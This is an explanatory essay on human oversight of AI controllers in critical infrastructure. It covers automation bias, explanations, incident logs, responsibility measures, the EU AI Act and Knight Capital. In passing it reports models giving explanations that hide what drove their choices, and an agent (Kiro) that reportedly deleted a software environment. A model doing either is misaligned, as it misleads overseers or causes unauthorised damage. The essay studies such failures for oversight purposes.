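*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. The best place to study it would be a real control room with experienced staff, but the available experiments mostly use simulations, students or people from other professions.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes an experiment in which 47 participants dealt with three faults in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. About half had an extra panel where an AI predicted failures, named the root cause and suggested an exact control setting. These participants responded faster, had fewer alarms and reported a lighter workload. But they were less aware of what was happening in the plant and worse at stabilising the system as a whole. The two groups differed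 little in how often they recovered the plant or how serious the consequences were. Eye tracking showed that participants with the panel looked at its suggestions more than at the written procedures.

The researchers treated the AI's advice as optimal, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch bad advice. But participants who had relied on the advice knew less about the state of the plant, which suggests they might have struggled if it had stopped. Experienced operators might have kept better track of the plant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a similar simulation in which most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, with an average age of 25.

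*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
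|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The order of events resembles the night at the pumping station, when a series of harmless changes came before the dangerous one. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The percentages would not apply directly to a control room, or even to a clinic, because the study did not use a working product and 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, since people would have less reason to expect them.

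Other results are much less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants made an identification on their own, then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 percent of trials, and participants from the US Military Academy at West Point did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice, often called *algorithm aversion*, also does harm if the controller is usually right. The experiment did not test cases in which the AI fails to report a fault and the person misses it too.

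The choice of participants may explain some of the disagreement about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. In studies where experts did tasks from their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, so expertise and a realistic task do not always prevent the bias.

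The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected suggestions from an AI on a labelling task. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra work, or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Operators will therefore probably use a veto more readily if it is a single button than if it opens a form.

People can also put in the effort and still miss the error. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. A log of which screens an operator opened would therefore be weak evidence that she had supervised the system.

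According to *Check the box!*, automation bias fell in flight-simulator studies when participants were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Participants also did better when researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify what the system reported. Adding a second crew member did not help, because crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. This is a reason for some caution about peer review of the kind Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage. A colleague who examines a change separately, before seeing the AI's reasoning, might do better than a second person at the same screen.

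### Whether explanations help people catch errors

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from a factory. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) describes an experiment in which workers inspected products with the help of an AI that predicted defects. The researchers randomly gave some workers a heatmap showing where the AI located the possible defect. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9 percent of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4 percent for those without, and accepted 98.6 percent of the correct ones, compared with 93.5 percent. If the heatmaps had only made workers more suspicious, they would have overruled more of the correct predictions too.

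A heatmap shows a worker who has the product at hand where to look. An operator at a pumping station cannot inspect a pipe under a road, so an explanation of the pressure change would have given her nothing to check.

Information that people cannot check themselves seems to help much less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its two leading answers made people considerably more accurate on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. This difference did not appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers.

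Better displays can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of how people check the recorded steps of an AI agent. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, participants found errors faster and felt surer of their decisions, but their final accuracy hardly changed. Saving time is useful, but the extra confidence is a risk if it leads a supervisor to stop looking sooner.

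Air traffic controllers made good use of explanations in a relaxed setting. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two AI agents manage simulated traffic while a display showed which aircraft each agent was taking into account. The controllers noticed that one agent, called Hawk, was treating an aircraft catching up with another at 12 knots as a risk, though they considered that speed difference negligible. They had found a general fault in how Hawk assessed risk. The sessions had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the display contributed. The controllers' knowledge of how traffic behaves clearly helped.

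*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another air traffic agent, with a tool for replaying its decisions step by step in training and validation, but warns that this much detail would burden controllers during routine work. The water utility could likewise separate detailed review from live supervision. An engineer who reviewed a month of pressure changes might notice that the AI controller was repeatedly straining the oldest mains, a pattern the night operator could not have seen in sixty seconds.

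A controller that uses a language model could also produce fluent explanations that are wrong. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) rests on the assumption that such explanations mislead operators. It acknowledges that this assumption was not tested on operators, and suggests that even a study with about ten participants would be informative. Until somebody runs such a study, an organisation that adds written explanations to its control-room screens is guessing about their effect.

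### Ben Green's criticism, and reasons to keep a person

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. As Sterz and colleagues recount, he found calls to limit fully automated decisions and an emphasis on human discretion, but little evidence that people can supervise algorithms in the way these policies require. Critics including Green also worry that the presence of a human supervisor makes a flawed system look legitimate. He wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before they rely on them to do so. (What the law now demands of human oversight is a separate matter.)

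For the water utility, this would have meant testing the veto before putting the controller in charge. Engineers could have simulated a night shift with forty ordinary changes and a few dangerous ones, and counted how many dangerous ones the operators stopped. If the screen had shown the same information as on the night of the burst, the operators would have stopped hardly any, except by luck. The utility would have learned this before the print works flooded, and could have surveyed the pipes or lowered the pressure limit.

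Testing operators with planted faults has limits. If operators stopped all 20 planted faults, their true success rate could still be as low as 86 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Engineers can also plant only the faults they have thought of. Bainbridge made the same point about simulators, and argued that training for extreme situations must therefore teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

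Unforeseen situations are also the usual reason for keeping a human supervisor. Sterz and colleagues report the hope that people may judge unusual cases better than an AI, and they cite examples of operators who caught automated systems' errors. Douer and Meyer's analysis suggests we can expect this when the person has information that the automation lacks. A pump operator who takes calls from repair crews might hear that a main is leaking before any sensor shows it. She adds much less if everything she knows comes from the controller's screen.

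Liu and Xu (2025) argue in *Human-controllable AI* that people should set an AI system's goals and keep the final say over critical choices, especially those involving life, safety or social justice. A water company, for example, may have to choose which districts lose supply first in a drought, and few people would want software to decide that alone. But the board can make that choice in public, months ahead. This argument from values therefore strongly supports human authority over the controller's goals and limits, but gives much weaker support for letting a supervisor veto its actions in real time.

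Where decisions take minutes or longer, an organisation can leave them to its operators and have the AI propose options. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI decision-support tools in a power-grid control room. The tool offers several plans for relieving an overloaded line, and the operators choose one and carry it out. This should preserve more of their skill than only being able to veto the AI's decisions, though perhaps not all of it. Bainbridge warned that people who follow a computer's advice get no practice in working out solutions themselves.

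The power to stop a controller is worth keeping even when the operator cannot follow its decisions, because stopping it takes less knowledge than correcting it. She can act on a suspicion if stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot simply switch off, but a pumping station can hold its last pressure for an hour while somebody investigates. The utility would have to test that fallback and accept that most stops will be needless. It should also tell its operators in advance that it accepts this, since they are unlikely to stop the controller on a suspicion if they expect a reprimand each time they are wrong.

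## Reconstructing what happened and who caused it

After the main had split, the utility, the print works and perhaps a regulator would all want to know what had happened that night. The operator could tell them what she remembered. For the rest, they would depend on the equipment's records, and they could not recover any reading the equipment had not saved.

### What a log needs to contain

An investigator needs the sensor readings the controller received, its exact software version, the command it issued and the limits in force at the time. She also needs to know what the operator saw and did, and which commands the pumps would have accepted. The clocks on all this equipment have to agree. An invented log of the night might look like this.

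| Time | Entry | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10:00 | Outlet pressure 4.2 bar, reservoir 58% full, electricity at night rate | What information the controller had |
| 02:10:01 | Controller version 7.3, installed 9 January | Which software made the choice |
| 02:10:01 | Limits 3.5 to 5.5 bar, last changed in May by the chief engineer | Whether the choice was within the limits, and who set them |
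| 02:10:02 | Command: raise pressure to 5.1 bar | What the controller did |
| 02:10:03 | Screen shows "4.2 → 5.1" and a 60-second veto | What the operator could see |
| 02:11:03 | No veto | Whether she intervened |
| 02:11:04 | Pumps accept the command; their own maximum is 7 bar | What the equipment would have let through |
| 02:58:16 | Flow jumps and pressure falls | When the main split |

Clock errors matter most when somebody had only a minute to act. Suppose the phone system recorded a call at 02:10:50 from a repair crew reporting a leak on that main, 13 seconds before the operator's time to veto ran out. She would then have to explain why she didn't use the veto. But if the phone system's clock was 30 seconds slow, the crew really called at 02:11:20, too late for her to use it. For this reason, investigators of the Iberian blackout could not settle the order of some events.

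Even with this log, an investigator could not tell whether the operator had accepted the change or missed it. She also could not tell why the controller chose 5.1 bar instead of 4.8, how thick the pipe wall was, or whether the main would have held at 4.2 bar.

Records of an AI system's runs should preserve inputs as carefully as outputs. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs by AI agents and asked language models to find the step at which each run had gone wrong. One method picked the right step 30 percent of the time with the full record, 19 percent without the inputs to each step, and 17 percent when the description of the system was also removed. They also reviewed 184 failures in an older collection that kept only the agents' outputs, and concluded that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 percent of them.

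The file should also include recent changes to the AI system. The customer-service system in *CARE* (2026) collects changes to an agent's instructions and tools along with the record of each failure. It also checks how well the agent's training covered similar situations. At the utility, this would mean checking whether the controller had ever trained on mains close to failing.

### Replaying the controller, and replaying the pipe

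An investigator can read in the log what the controller did. To find out why, she could load version 7.3, give it the same readings and check that it again sets the pressure to 5.1 bar. Then she could change one reading at a time. If the controller holds the pressure at 4.2 bar when electricity is expensive, the price influenced the original setting. She doesn't need to know about the pipes to do this, but she does need an exact copy of the controller. The developers who retrained their building controller every day would have had to save about ninety versions for a three-month trial.

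A copy can also look exact when it isn't. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) reports an example from a test environment for AI agents in which tools failed at random. The researchers restarted the environment from snapshots whose *hashes*, short digital fingerprints of the data, matched the original. When tools failed 5 percent of the time, 9 of 24 restarted runs diverged from the original, and at 20 percent, 20 of 24 did. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every run matched.

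The restarted copies had all matched one another, so an investigator who compared only the reruns would have noticed nothing wrong. The practical harm is less certain, because the test used a fixed script instead of an AI model, and the final result of each task was the same despite the differences along the way. Exact replay may be impossible with a model that a company accesses over the internet, in which case an investigator would have to run the model many times and compare how often it makes each choice.

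Whether a different command would have saved the main is a question about the pipe. Engineers could dig it up and measure the thinnest part of the wall. For a thin-walled pipe, a simple approximation is

*burst pressure = 2 × strength of the metal × wall thickness ÷ diameter*.

Suppose the main is 300 millimetres wide, the iron has a strength of 100 newtons per square millimetre, and corrosion has left 0.7 millimetres of wall. The main should then burst at about 4.7 bar, so a veto would have saved it. But if the wall measurement could be wrong by 0.1 millimetres either way, the burst pressure is between 4.0 and 5.3 bar. According to the log, the main had been carrying 4.2 bar, so the lowest values are ruled out. If the burst pressure was near the top of the range, 5.1 bar should not have broken the pipe by itself. Frost or a passing lorry must then have added to the strain, and might have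 broken the main at 4.2 bar too, so even a perfect record of the pumping station would not show whether a veto would have saved it.

Investigators have an easier job when the governed system is software, because they may be able to restore it and try a different action. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tests a diagnosis of an AI agent's failure by applying the suggested correction and running the agent again. It acknowledges that a correction can work without addressing the earliest cause. For example, pressing the veto might have kept the main intact, but the pipe would still have been corroded. For a physical plant, investigators have to use a simulator, and one built before the accident may well not include the mechanism that caused it.

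### Explanations, and a model's own account

Explanation methods estimate how much each input affected an output, but they can fail even on simple rules. Suppose the controller raises the pressure if electricity is cheap or the reservoir is low, and that night both were true. Changing either input alone leaves the command at 5.1 bar, so a method that changes one input at a time will wrongly indicate that neither mattered. Testing combinations solves the problem for two inputs, but twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, so a practical method may have to sample them or make simplifying assumptions. Even a correct result shows only how the command depended on the readings. To learn why training produced that dependence, an investigator has to ask the developers what they rewarded.

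Cano Córdoba (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025) proposes measuring from an agent's behaviour whether it was steering towards a harmful result. *Agency* is how much its choices could change the probability of that result, and the *intention quotient* is how far up that range its actual choices put the probability. If the pumping controller could have kept the risk of a burst anywhere from 1 to 5 percent, and its choices made the risk 4 percent, its intention quotient is (4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 0.75. This score would not prove the controller was pursuing a burst, since saving money may have required high pressure. The calculation also needs the probabilities of a burst, which nobody at the utility knew.

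A controller that uses a language model can write out its reasons, but those reasons may leave out what drove the choice. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, arranged sample questions so that the right answer was always "A". The models began to favour "A" on new questions and gave explanations that did not mention the pattern. Asking a model to check its own reasoning may not help much. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp summarise, researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and attributed the same claims to a user, a tool or a memory. Models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

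An investigator can still use a stated reason as a lead. If the controller wrote that it raised the pressure because the reservoir was low, she can rerun the controller with a full reservoir and see whether the command changes.

### Dividing responsibility among many contributors

The cheap electricity and the low reservoir each sufficed, so neither was decisive. The same thing happens with people and companies. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from an election that a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No voter could have changed the result alone, yet it seems odd to say that none of them caused it. They count an actor as a cause if the outcome would have depended on that actor after some changes to what others did. The actor's *degree of responsibility* is

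*1 ÷ (N + 1)*,

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the actor decisive. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch sides before one more switch changes the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters is decisive and has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

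Suppose a power grid collapses if at least 10 plants disconnect, and 50 disconnect independently. One plant would be decisive only if 40 of the others had stayed connected, so N is 40 and each plant's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), or 1/41.

| Plants that disconnect | Other changes needed | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 10 | 1/11 |
| 50 | 40 | 1/41 |

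Engineers can learn from the figure of 1/41 that 41 owners would have had to act to prevent the collapse, so repairing one plant would have achieved nothing. But the figure is a perverse guide to discipline, because the same violation by a plant owner carries a much smaller degree of responsibility if forty other owners break the rule too.

The degrees do not add up to 1 either, so a court could not use them to divide compensation. Their sum is about 1.2 with 50 disconnections and 10 with 10 disconnections. They also depend on who counts as one actor. A company that owned 41 of the 50 plants could point to a degree of 1/41 for each plant, but the company as a whole would have a degree of 1, because the grid would have survived if all its plants had stayed connected.

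*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) instead uses the Shapley value, which averages an actor's contribution over every order in which the actors could join. These values do add up to one, and each of the 50 plants would get 1/50. The two measures differ more when one actor is harder to replace. Suppose preventing an accident would have required a provider and at least one of two operating companies. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all three a degree of 1/2, while the Shapley value gives the provider 2/3 and each company 1/6.

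Both calculations need a causal model, and a small change to the model can change the result completely. If each disconnection triggers the next, much as in Spain, any of the first ten owners could have stopped the collapse by keeping its plant connected. Each of the ten has a degree of 1, and the other forty have a degree of 0 because the grid had already collapsed. Investigators need to know the mechanism and the order of events before they can apply the formula.

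The formula does not account for duty or fault. An owner whose relay disconnected as the rules required gets the same 1/41 as one who had set the relay wrongly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement based on how normal each actor's conduct was, which might distinguish the two owners. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out actors' intentions and the alternatives they had, and accept that moral judgements need both.

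They account for knowledge separately, as *degree of blame*. This is an actor's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the actor considered possible beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of holding that rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

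Suppose the pump operator believed there was a one in 10,000 chance that a change would burst a main that would otherwise have held. Her degree of blame would be 0.0001. A court may instead ask what someone should have known. If the utility's repair records would have shown its asset manager that the chance was one in 50, then by that standard the manager's degree of blame for approving the pressure range would be 0.02. The arithmetic is easy, so the parties would mostly argue over whether to use what a person believed or what they should have known.

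### Software that looks for the faulty step

Researchers have tried to automate finding the step that caused a failure when several AI agents share a task. They usually look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. The Who&When benchmark of 2025 contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 percent, and some methods did worse than chance.

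*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. Its program maps which steps used the output of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each error came from and what it affected. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings. Another agent compared two rankings and missed a film that was in both, which made its count wrong. Three steps later, that count became the final answer. The program traced the error back to the comparison. It ruled out the retrieval step as the source because the table had contained the missing film.

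They also tested it on *Who&When Pro*, a newer collection of 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's developers created each failure by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know where the fault is.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
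| Deng and colleagues | Text sample from *Who&When Pro* | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, reading the log | Their own 220 failures | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, also rerunning the agents | Their own 220 failures | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Better language models account for part of the progress. With the model that produced Deng and colleagues' highest scores, the simple prompting methods of 2025 already find 18 to 32 percent of the decisive steps on Who&When and 64 to 70 percent on the newer collection, which is clearly an easier test. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the newer collection's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Inserted errors can also leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one agent's runs, picking the last step with any written reasoning finds the error 99.7 percent of the time. A program trained on such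 labels could learn to rely on that pattern and then pick the wrong step in a real failure.

The labels on real failures are open to dispute. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three people marked the steps that contributed to each failure. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one person. A program's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from a benchmark's single answer.

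Some of this disagreement is about which rule to use for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues blame a checking agent that failed to catch an earlier mistake when that was its job. At the water utility, that would mean blaming the operator, who had a veto and let the change through. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells labellers to prefer the first step at which an agent had enough information to proceed correctly, which would probably clear her. A program using either rule would not identify the manager who never ordered a pipe survey, because the log has no entry for something he didn't do months earlier. A utility that bought such a tool would also be adopting its rule about blame.

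Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to naming causes from a finished transcript, because a reader cannot tell what caused the failure from what merely happened alongside it. Counts across many logs can mislead in a similar way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of tests in which attackers tried to make AI agents act unsafely, and found that 84.9 percent of the successful attacks had arrived in responses from online services. But 84.6 percent of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, so the count does not show that attacks through services are more likely to succeed.

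*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead proposes rerunning an agent many times from a chosen step, letting it choose again, and measuring how the range of outcomes shifts. So far, its validation uses only artificial causal models. Some failures will remain unexplained, and investigators need to be allowed to say so. *CARE* keeps a label for failures with several causes or an unknown cause, partly so that developers don't retrain a model to work around a broken tool. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a finding of "contested" when two record systems disagree, for example about whether a shipment took place.

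### Inquiries with and without blame

A safety inquiry and a court may use the same log for different purposes. Under the international rules for investigating air accidents, the sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, nobody may use the accident board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, but courts can admit its investigators' factual findings. The panel on the Iberian blackout likewise left it to others to determine liability.

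The main argument for excluding blame is that people then say more. If the pump operator had dozed off, she could admit it to a safety inquiry, and investigators could then look at the length of the night shift. At a disciplinary hearing, she would be tempted to say she had read the screen, and nobody could use the log to prove otherwise. A safety inquiry can also examine causes that didn't involve breaking a rule. If nobody had a legal duty to survey the main, a court looking for a breach might ignore the missing survey. A safety inquiry could still recommend surveying every main of the same age.

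Unlike an inquiry that only makes recommendations, one that assigns blame lets the people harmed challenge the company's account, and as a result the company may lose money or somebody may lose a job. The owner of a flooded print works is entitled to want this. But an inquiry that assigns blame examines a narrower question, and its witnesses are more guarded.

The two can run side by side if the law treats statements and recordings differently. An operator's admission exists only because she chose to speak, and punishing her for it would teach her colleagues to keep quiet. The controller's log exists whether or not anyone is afraid, so there is much less reason to keep it from a court. The risk is that a company expecting a lawsuit will record less, which is one reason to let somebody else decide what it must record. (What the law already requires is a separate matter.)

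AI has no settled equivalent of aviation's system for collecting, investigating and sharing reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards institute NIST, presents that system as a comparison for AI. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists poor documentation of deployed systems and the difficulty of getting companies to disclose incidents among its main concerns.

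### Who should hold the records

The utility needs its sensor data every day, so it is the obvious party to keep it, but it may also be the defendant. The provider has the old versions of the controller and may regard them as trade secrets. Each could damage the other's case by losing a file. The utility could reasonably keep the operating log, while the provider deposits every controller version it installs with an independent body that would release it only to an investigator or a court.

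The controller should have no power over the log. An agent with permission to delete a software environment, as Kiro reportedly had at AWS, could delete any records stored there.

The utility could also send an outside body a hash of its log every hour. The hash reveals nothing useful about the contents, but if anyone later altered an entry, the log would no longer match its hash. A matching hash would not show that the log was complete to begin with. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshots had matching hashes but lacked the one number needed to repeat the run. An outside engineer could look for such omissions before an accident by trying to replay an ordinary night from the records.

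## What regulators require of the organisation in charge

A utility that expects a lawsuit may prefer to keep few records, but a regulator can order it to keep more. Regulators also decide much of what an organisation must do before it lets an AI controller run its plant. They decide whether the organisation can later defend itself by blaming the software, and in most licensed industries it can't.

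### Delegating the work and keeping the duty

An organisation licensed to supply water, run a bank or operate part of a power grid normally keeps all the duties of its licence when somebody else does the work. British financial firms, for example, remain fully responsible for functions they outsource. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates these firms, also requires them to obtain promises from suppliers. A supplier must agree to disclose developments that could affect its work, cooperate with the regulator, and give the firm, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises.

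The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, it argued that no official had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, holding that an organisation is responsible for deploying such a system and using its output.

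The duty is often less strict than it sounds. Regulators publish guidance, tend to go easier on firms that followed it, and find it hard to justify a severe penalty for one failure at a well-run firm. Reed and colleagues conclude that a duty to achieve a result becomes something like due diligence in practice, which demands more than reasonable care but less than a guarantee. The water utility might therefore escape a fine for the burst main. It would still have to explain the burst to its regulator itself, and a letter from the provider would not be enough.

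### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds duties specific to AI and splits them between the provider and the operating organisation. Its most detailed rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include safety components of critical infrastructure. Providers must build these systems to record events automatically and must supply instructions for their use.

Providers must also design the systems so that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" (European Commission, *Article 14*, an online copy of the amended text). The people on duty must be able "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, adds that a system should, where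 appropriate, have built-in limits it cannot override. At the pumping station, that would mean enforcing the 5.5 bar limit in the pumps as well as in the controller's software.

Understanding a controller's capacities and limitations is much easier than understanding each of its decisions. A provider might partly meet this requirement with a manual stating that the controller has no data on the condition of the pipes. The utility's engineers would have learned more about their risk from that sentence than from a full explanation of the pressure change. But Article 14 sets no minimum time for an operator to respond, and it requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could argue that a sixty-second veto was enough, although the operator could not tell which change to stop.

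Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the operating organisation must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Reed and colleagues consider the duty to suspend absolute, but they read most of these requirements as duties of care, since the organisation promises to have monitoring in place and does not promise that nothing will go wrong.

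At the utility, the operator had authority and may have had training. The competence required depends on the job, and the Act does not specify whether an operator is competent if she knows the controller well but knows little about the pipes. Article 26 also does not require anyone to survey a water main. It leaves other legal duties in force, so any duty to inspect the network has to come from water law.

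The organisation must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Investigating a complicated accident can take longer. The final report on the Iberian blackout came out almost eleven months after the event, so a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them before the panel finished.

The Act partly deals with controllers that keep changing. A provider can describe planned changes in its original assessment of the system, and changes within that plan do not require a new assessment. This could cover a controller that retrains every day, provided the plan really limits what retraining can do. Providers of infrastructure systems make the assessment themselves. Among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve an outside assessment body, according to the preamble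 to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act.

### Which controllers the Act covers

The infrastructure category covers critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55*, lawmakers chose these because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt social and economic life. Fisheries and chemical plants are not on the list, though an AI component in a regulated product may come under other parts of the Act.

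McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, gives two further conditions for a system in a listed sector to count as high-risk. The system must be intended as a safety component, and a government must have designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but fall outside these rules at a small one.

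The draft guidelines interpret "safety component" narrowly, as the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* show.

| Use of AI | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting traffic lights | Yes |
| Sensing pressure in a water network | Yes |
| Detecting grid anomalies to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes |
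| Detecting grid anomalies for an operator to check | No |
| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, where an error can affect stability | No |

The two anomaly detectors are hard to tell apart, since an operator who checks an anomaly is presumably deciding whether to act on it. The Commission says it left out the imbalance forecasts because they have no direct link to harm, but the Iberian blackout resulted from a chain of indirect effects.

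An AI pressure sensor is on the list, but the pumping controller that decides what the pressure should be might not count as a safety component, because its provider could call it a tool for saving electricity. Under the 2026 amendment, systems used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation are not safety components unless their failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety. A controller that could send 7 bar into an old network arguably meets that condition, although it did not malfunction on the night of the burst. The provider's description of its product should not settle the matter, but the operating organisation would be wise to ask for the classification in writing.

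These duties begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than lawmakers first planned. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and that lawmakers chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards. For safety components of products such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. A high-risk system already in use before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private utility that installs its controller in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to redesign it significantly, even if doing so would make it safer.

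### Knight Capital

Other rules limit what a controller can do without requiring anyone to understand it. For example, the American market access rule of 2010 requires firms that trade on stock exchanges to have controls that block orders above preset capital limits and orders that appear to be mistakes. Each firm must keep these controls under its own direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The first company penalised under the rule was Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

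The software used fixed rules and no machine learning. Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A new trading programme for small investors was due to start that morning at the New York Stock Exchange, and the code Knight had written for it reused a marker that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. In 2005 it had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function. If switched on, Power Peg would keep sending orders.

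In late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work, and nobody did. At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began sending staff emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 in all, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

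While handling 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market, which led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its staff could see that something was wrong but could not tell what. In one attempt to stop the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

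Knight did have a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted trades, but nobody had connected it to anything that could stop the router. The positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. In October 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, fined Knight $12 million. It cited the missing controls, the way Knight had installed and tested its code, and the lack of guidance for staff in such an emergency. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

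The SEC had reconstructed the error in detail, but its case hardly depended on what the error was. A working cap would have stopped the router whether the cause was old code, a typing mistake or a neural network. It would also have worked while the staff were still looking for the cause, and would have limited the damage from any wrong guesses they made.

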